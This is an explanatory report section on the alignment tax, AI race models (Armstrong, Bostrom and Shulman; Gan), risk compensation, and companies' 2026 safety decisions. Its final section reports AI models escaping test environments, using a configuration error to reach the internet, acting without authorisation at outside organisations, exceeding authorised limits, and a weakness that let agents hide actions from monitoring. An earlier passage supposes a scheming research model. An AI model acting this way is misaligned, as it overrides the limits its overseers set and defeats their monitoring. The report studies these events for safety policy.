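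Developers could try to remove the most dangerous knowledge from a model, which Shah and colleagues call capability suppression. Ideally, restoring a suppressed ability would take about as much work as creating it in a model that had never had it. Existing methods don't remove knowledge that thoroughly, but even making the ability somewhat harder to restore reduces the risk, particularly if the company keeps the model on its own servers.

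Suppressing a model's dangerous knowledge could hinder alignment research. A model without knowledge of hacking can't do much to test whether a monitor would catch a hacker. One solution would be to maintain two variants of the model, one without the dangerous knowledge for the public and one with it for alignment researchers. The research variant would be subject to stricter safety measures, which might include limiting access to a few approved people, cutting the model off from outside networks and monitoring everything it does.

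This would defend well against misuse by outsiders, but much less well against harm arising from the model's own motives. The most knowledgeable variant would be helping to design its successors, so if it were scheming, it would be in an ideal position to do harm. The company would also need to assess both variants, because evidence that one is safe might not apply to the other.

Many alignment projects could use the safer variant. For example, neither making a model less sycophantic nor checking the statistics in a paper requires knowledge of hacking. The more work developers can give to the safer variant, the less they lose by restricting the other one. Gooen hoped for this kind of benefit when he proposed concentrating the safety tax on the most dangerous actions.

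### How agents compare with narrower designs

General agents are on the safety-capability frontier for alignment research because no other available design does as much of it. A theorem prover can't run experiments, and Scientist AI and MONA remain largely untried. But the most useful available design is on the frontier however dangerous it is, unless a safer one is equally useful, so a place on the frontier is no evidence that general agents are safe enough.

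Developers can also choose how much freedom to give the agents. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents had a fixed budget for each attempt, and they couldn't train a model until a monitor had approved the code. They worked on small models, and a separate program scored the results. This setup is close to one of Drexler's bounded services, and it has produced the best results so far. Kirgis's agents had six days to pursue a question however they liked and achieved little. The tasks differed too much to show that limits improve research. But limits seem to do little harm when people can measure success, and extra freedom doesn't yet help much on tasks where success is hard to measure.

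For now, developers can probably get most of the benefit of automated alignment research by giving agents narrow tasks, which is less risky than giving them broad ones. That could change if agents become good at deciding what to study. Agents with broad tasks might then make discoveries that agents with narrow tasks would miss, and developers would have to decide whether those discoveries were worth the additional risk.

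Neither kind of agent can yet take over from people in judging whether a successor is safe. Agents can collect evidence that it is safe far faster than people can, but more evidence won't help if people can't tell whether all of it depends on the same mistake. The plan would then have a capability ceiling set by how well people can judge the assessment, rather than by how much research the agents can do.

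## How competition changes the choice of design

A company that gives its research agents only narrow tasks may fall behind a rival that assigns broad ones. The rival would keep most of the reward for getting ahead, while everyone would share the extra risk. Companies may therefore choose more dangerous designs than they would if they decided together, even if they all agree on how dangerous each design is.

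### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of this problem. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the winner's level of safety determines the risk for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

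Suppose there are n equally safe teams, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also takes an extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

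Each team chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 100%, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 50%, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. A third team would raise that chance to 67%. With two teams, either halving e or doubling μ would remove the risk entirely.

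The table works out what happens in the two-team example if team A tries to be safer than team B.

| Case | A's safety | B's safety | Chance of disaster | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| A takes every precaution and B doesn't react | 100% | 50% | 44% | 0.125 |
| B sees A's precautions and makes its best response | 100% | 82% | 12% | 0.33 |
| A secretly breaks its promise | 70% | 82% | 25% | 0.43 |
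| Both take every precaution | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |

If A raises its safety and B doesn't respond, A halves its own payoff and barely reduces the risk, because B usually wins. If B can see what A has done, B can take more care too, since it is likely to win anyway, and A then does better than in the original race. But A would do better still by secretly cutting its safety to about 70%, so B has good reason to respond only if it can check that A is keeping its promise.

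Information about capability has the opposite effect. In the two-team example, the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, so it is less careful when its lead is smaller.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people race in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's previous choices into account, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The game was much simpler than the decisions a company faces.

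*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, and each lab considers what it would lose in a catastrophe but not what its rivals would lose. As a result, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard 33 times as much as the three labs would require if they decided together.

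When the three labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for all three, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. If only one lab slows to that pace, the other two cut the share of their computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if each immediately published everything it learned about capability, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign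 rivals can read what they publish.

### Spending safety on performance

Better safety technology may not reduce overall risk, even if it makes safe designs easier to adopt. In a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors, companies can respond to it by accepting more risk elsewhere. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* gives the example of a breakthrough that lets companies align many of their systems cheaply. Several years later, the systems they release are as risky as before, because each company has used the breakthrough to build something more powerful. This is called risk compensation. Seatbelts and bicycle helmets may also encourage people to take more risks, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit, whereas companies have an added incentive to take risks because they want to beat their rivals.

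The five invented designs from the start of the report show how this can happen. Suppose a discovery cuts the risk of every design by the same proportion. The table shows which design each of three developers would choose. The developers differ in how many units of research they would give up to avoid one percentage point of risk.

| Units given up per point of risk | Before the discovery | After a 60% cut in risk | After a 90% cut in risk |
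|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, 5% risk | D, 2% risk | D, 0.5% risk |
| 0.1 | D, 5% risk | E, 8% risk | E, 2% risk |
| 0.05 | E, 20% risk | E, 8% risk | E, 2% risk |

The 60% cut makes every design safer, but it leads the second developer to switch from D to E, so that developer's risk rises from 5% to 8%. The larger cut reduces the risk even after the switch. The third developer was already using the most capable design, so it gets the full reduction in risk. Modeling Cooperation concludes the same from Trager's model, that small safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies have already made performance as high as they can.

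With only five designs, a developer has to make large jumps, which exaggerates the effect. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in risk highly unlikely, because it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins the race. More plausibly, risk will fall by less than people expect. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

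A lab can also respond to other people's safety research by doing less of its own. *Notes on risk compensation* treats this separately, as crowding out. Some of the money that funders put into safety research outside the companies may therefore replace what the companies would have spent.

### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that safety measures can be harmful even without a race. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

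1. AI will eventually fail badly, for example by causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Safety measures might prevent the failure altogether, but they would have to be extremely reliable to justify the risk of a worse failure later. Suppose AI would otherwise kill 10,000 people in a disaster, and a safety measure postpones the failure until it would kill a million. The measure reduces expected deaths only if it also makes the chance that AI never fails more than 99%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can be that reliable, because they depend on fallible people and equipment, and because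 preventing every disaster takes much more precision than causing one.

This calculation counts only the first failure. If people keep building more powerful AI after the small disaster, they may suffer the large one as well. The philosophers consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though this makes the first successful attack much bigger. The philosophers agree, but reply that a small AI disaster might lead people to prevent later ones, and that AI which seems safe will attract more money and become dangerous sooner. They accept that these effects are hard to weigh. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far smaller than the failures they have in mind, but it gives some reason to doubt that a small disaster would lead people to prevent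 later ones, since OpenAI was training its most capable models again within months.

Another reply is to limit the damage when AI fails, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues argue that large disasters are much harder to undo than to cause, and that such measures may also postpone failure until AI is more powerful. But they concede that fixing handles to the rock could be worthwhile, even if the handles let her climb higher, if she could also grab them to slow her fall.

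The argument that safety measures lead developers to take more risk applies to some safe designs more than others. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the most important proposed safety measure is a pause, which would stop developers from building more powerful systems. A theorem prover in a sealed box also limits the risk, provided its owners don't use the proofs to build something stronger. The argument applies more strongly to a guardrail that lets a company release an agent it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

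### Low taxes and visible settings

Byrnes expects more developers to choose safety if the alignment tax is low. He compares it to an ordinary tax, which most people would pay at 0.1% rather than hire lawyers to avoid it or risk prison, but which many would try to escape at 80%. He doubts that any government could enforce safety rules perfectly, because people could do AI research in a hidden basement or a secret military base. Developers' willingness to comply would therefore still matter.

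Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, replied that what selfish developers lose by using a safer setting is secondary. People who want to prevent a race need safety measures that a law or an agreement can impose, and enforcing a setting requires being able to tell when a developer has changed it. Holtman would therefore judge a dial first by how easily outsiders can detect violations. Byrnes agreed that this was important and added it to his essay, but he considers it a separate advantage that doesn't make a low tax less useful.

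A simple calculation shows how the two advantages interact. A developer who cares only about profit will accept the tax if it is lower than the penalty for evasion times the chance of getting caught. Suppose the penalty is half of a project's value. If inspectors catch 10% of violations, the developer will accept a tax of up to 5% of that value. If they catch 60%, the developer will accept up to 30%. The developer would therefore adopt a design with a 20% tax only at the higher detection rate.

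In a race, a design that inspectors can easily verify may be better than the one with the lowest safety tax. Inspectors can rerun a proof checker or measure how much computing power one of Drexler's services has used. They would find it much harder to tell whether the people who approved each step of a MONA agent's work understood what they were approving.

### A tax that rises as research speeds up

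Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak at an intermediate level of power. If it does, AI may already be speeding up research when it reaches that level, and developers may have little time to do the extra safety work.

In Gan's model, the first half of the progress in capability takes about 15 months at full speed and the second half about 3, because better models speed up the research. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at a constant rate each month, so labs learn five times as much about safety in the first half as in the second. But three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half. To learn as much about safety in that half as in the first, a lab would have to take 15 months over it instead of 3. A month's pause would also lose the lab about a third of the second half's progress, compared with about a fifteenth of the first half's.

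If AI sped up safety research as much as capability research, the required tax would not have to rise for this reason. But so far, AI agents have helped mainly with safety problems that a program can score. Developers can also do some of the safety work early. In Gan's model, safety knowledge also protects later, stronger models, so a lab that pauses near the beginning still benefits at the end. Work on problems that appear only in the stronger models would have to wait until those models exist.

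### Restraint in 2026

In 2026, several companies had to decide whether to accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety when their rivals might not. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to the news sites Semafor and Transformer, it dropped that promise in February and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* follows a similar rule and is only as careful as its lead allows. A company in a close race can expect little in return for this conditional promise, because its rivals know that it probably won't have to pause.

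OpenAI did pause training, but only briefly. In August it paused some of its training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Alex Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). That pause lasted two weeks, but the company held back its largest planned training run for longer. In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

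OpenAI used the second pause to test whether teams of AI agents could break out of its research systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, as well as a serious one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. The company had its own reasons to want these flaws fixed, since it has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its pauses show that a company will stop on its own for days or weeks to deal with a danger it has already encountered, but not that it would accept a much longer delay to prevent one that hasn't appeared yet. In Gan's model, even a year's delay by all three labs leaves a 47% risk.

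Outsiders could check only part of this work. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, a less capable model. This is the year's best example of a company giving up capability for safety when no law required it. But the decision was easier because OpenAI had another model to sell, and many customers wouldn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.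 Shelving the model also did not undo the risks OpenAI had already taken by building and testing it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Accepting evaluators probably puts a company at far less of a disadvantage than slowing down would, so this was the easiest of the three proposals to adopt alone. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta competes with both, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

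Later that month, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which they agree to monitor their models, check that the controls work, and accept outside audits. An independent committee of each company's board will oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, if the accord led every lab to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would also race harder, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to about 4%. But an agreement between companies to limit their speed might raise problems under competition law.

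The companies met government officials on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Audits could provide some of the outside checking that Holtman wanted, but Gan notes that the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. In the two-team race, A's precautions made B safer only because B could see them, so an audit that a company's rivals never see gives them no such reason to be more careful.
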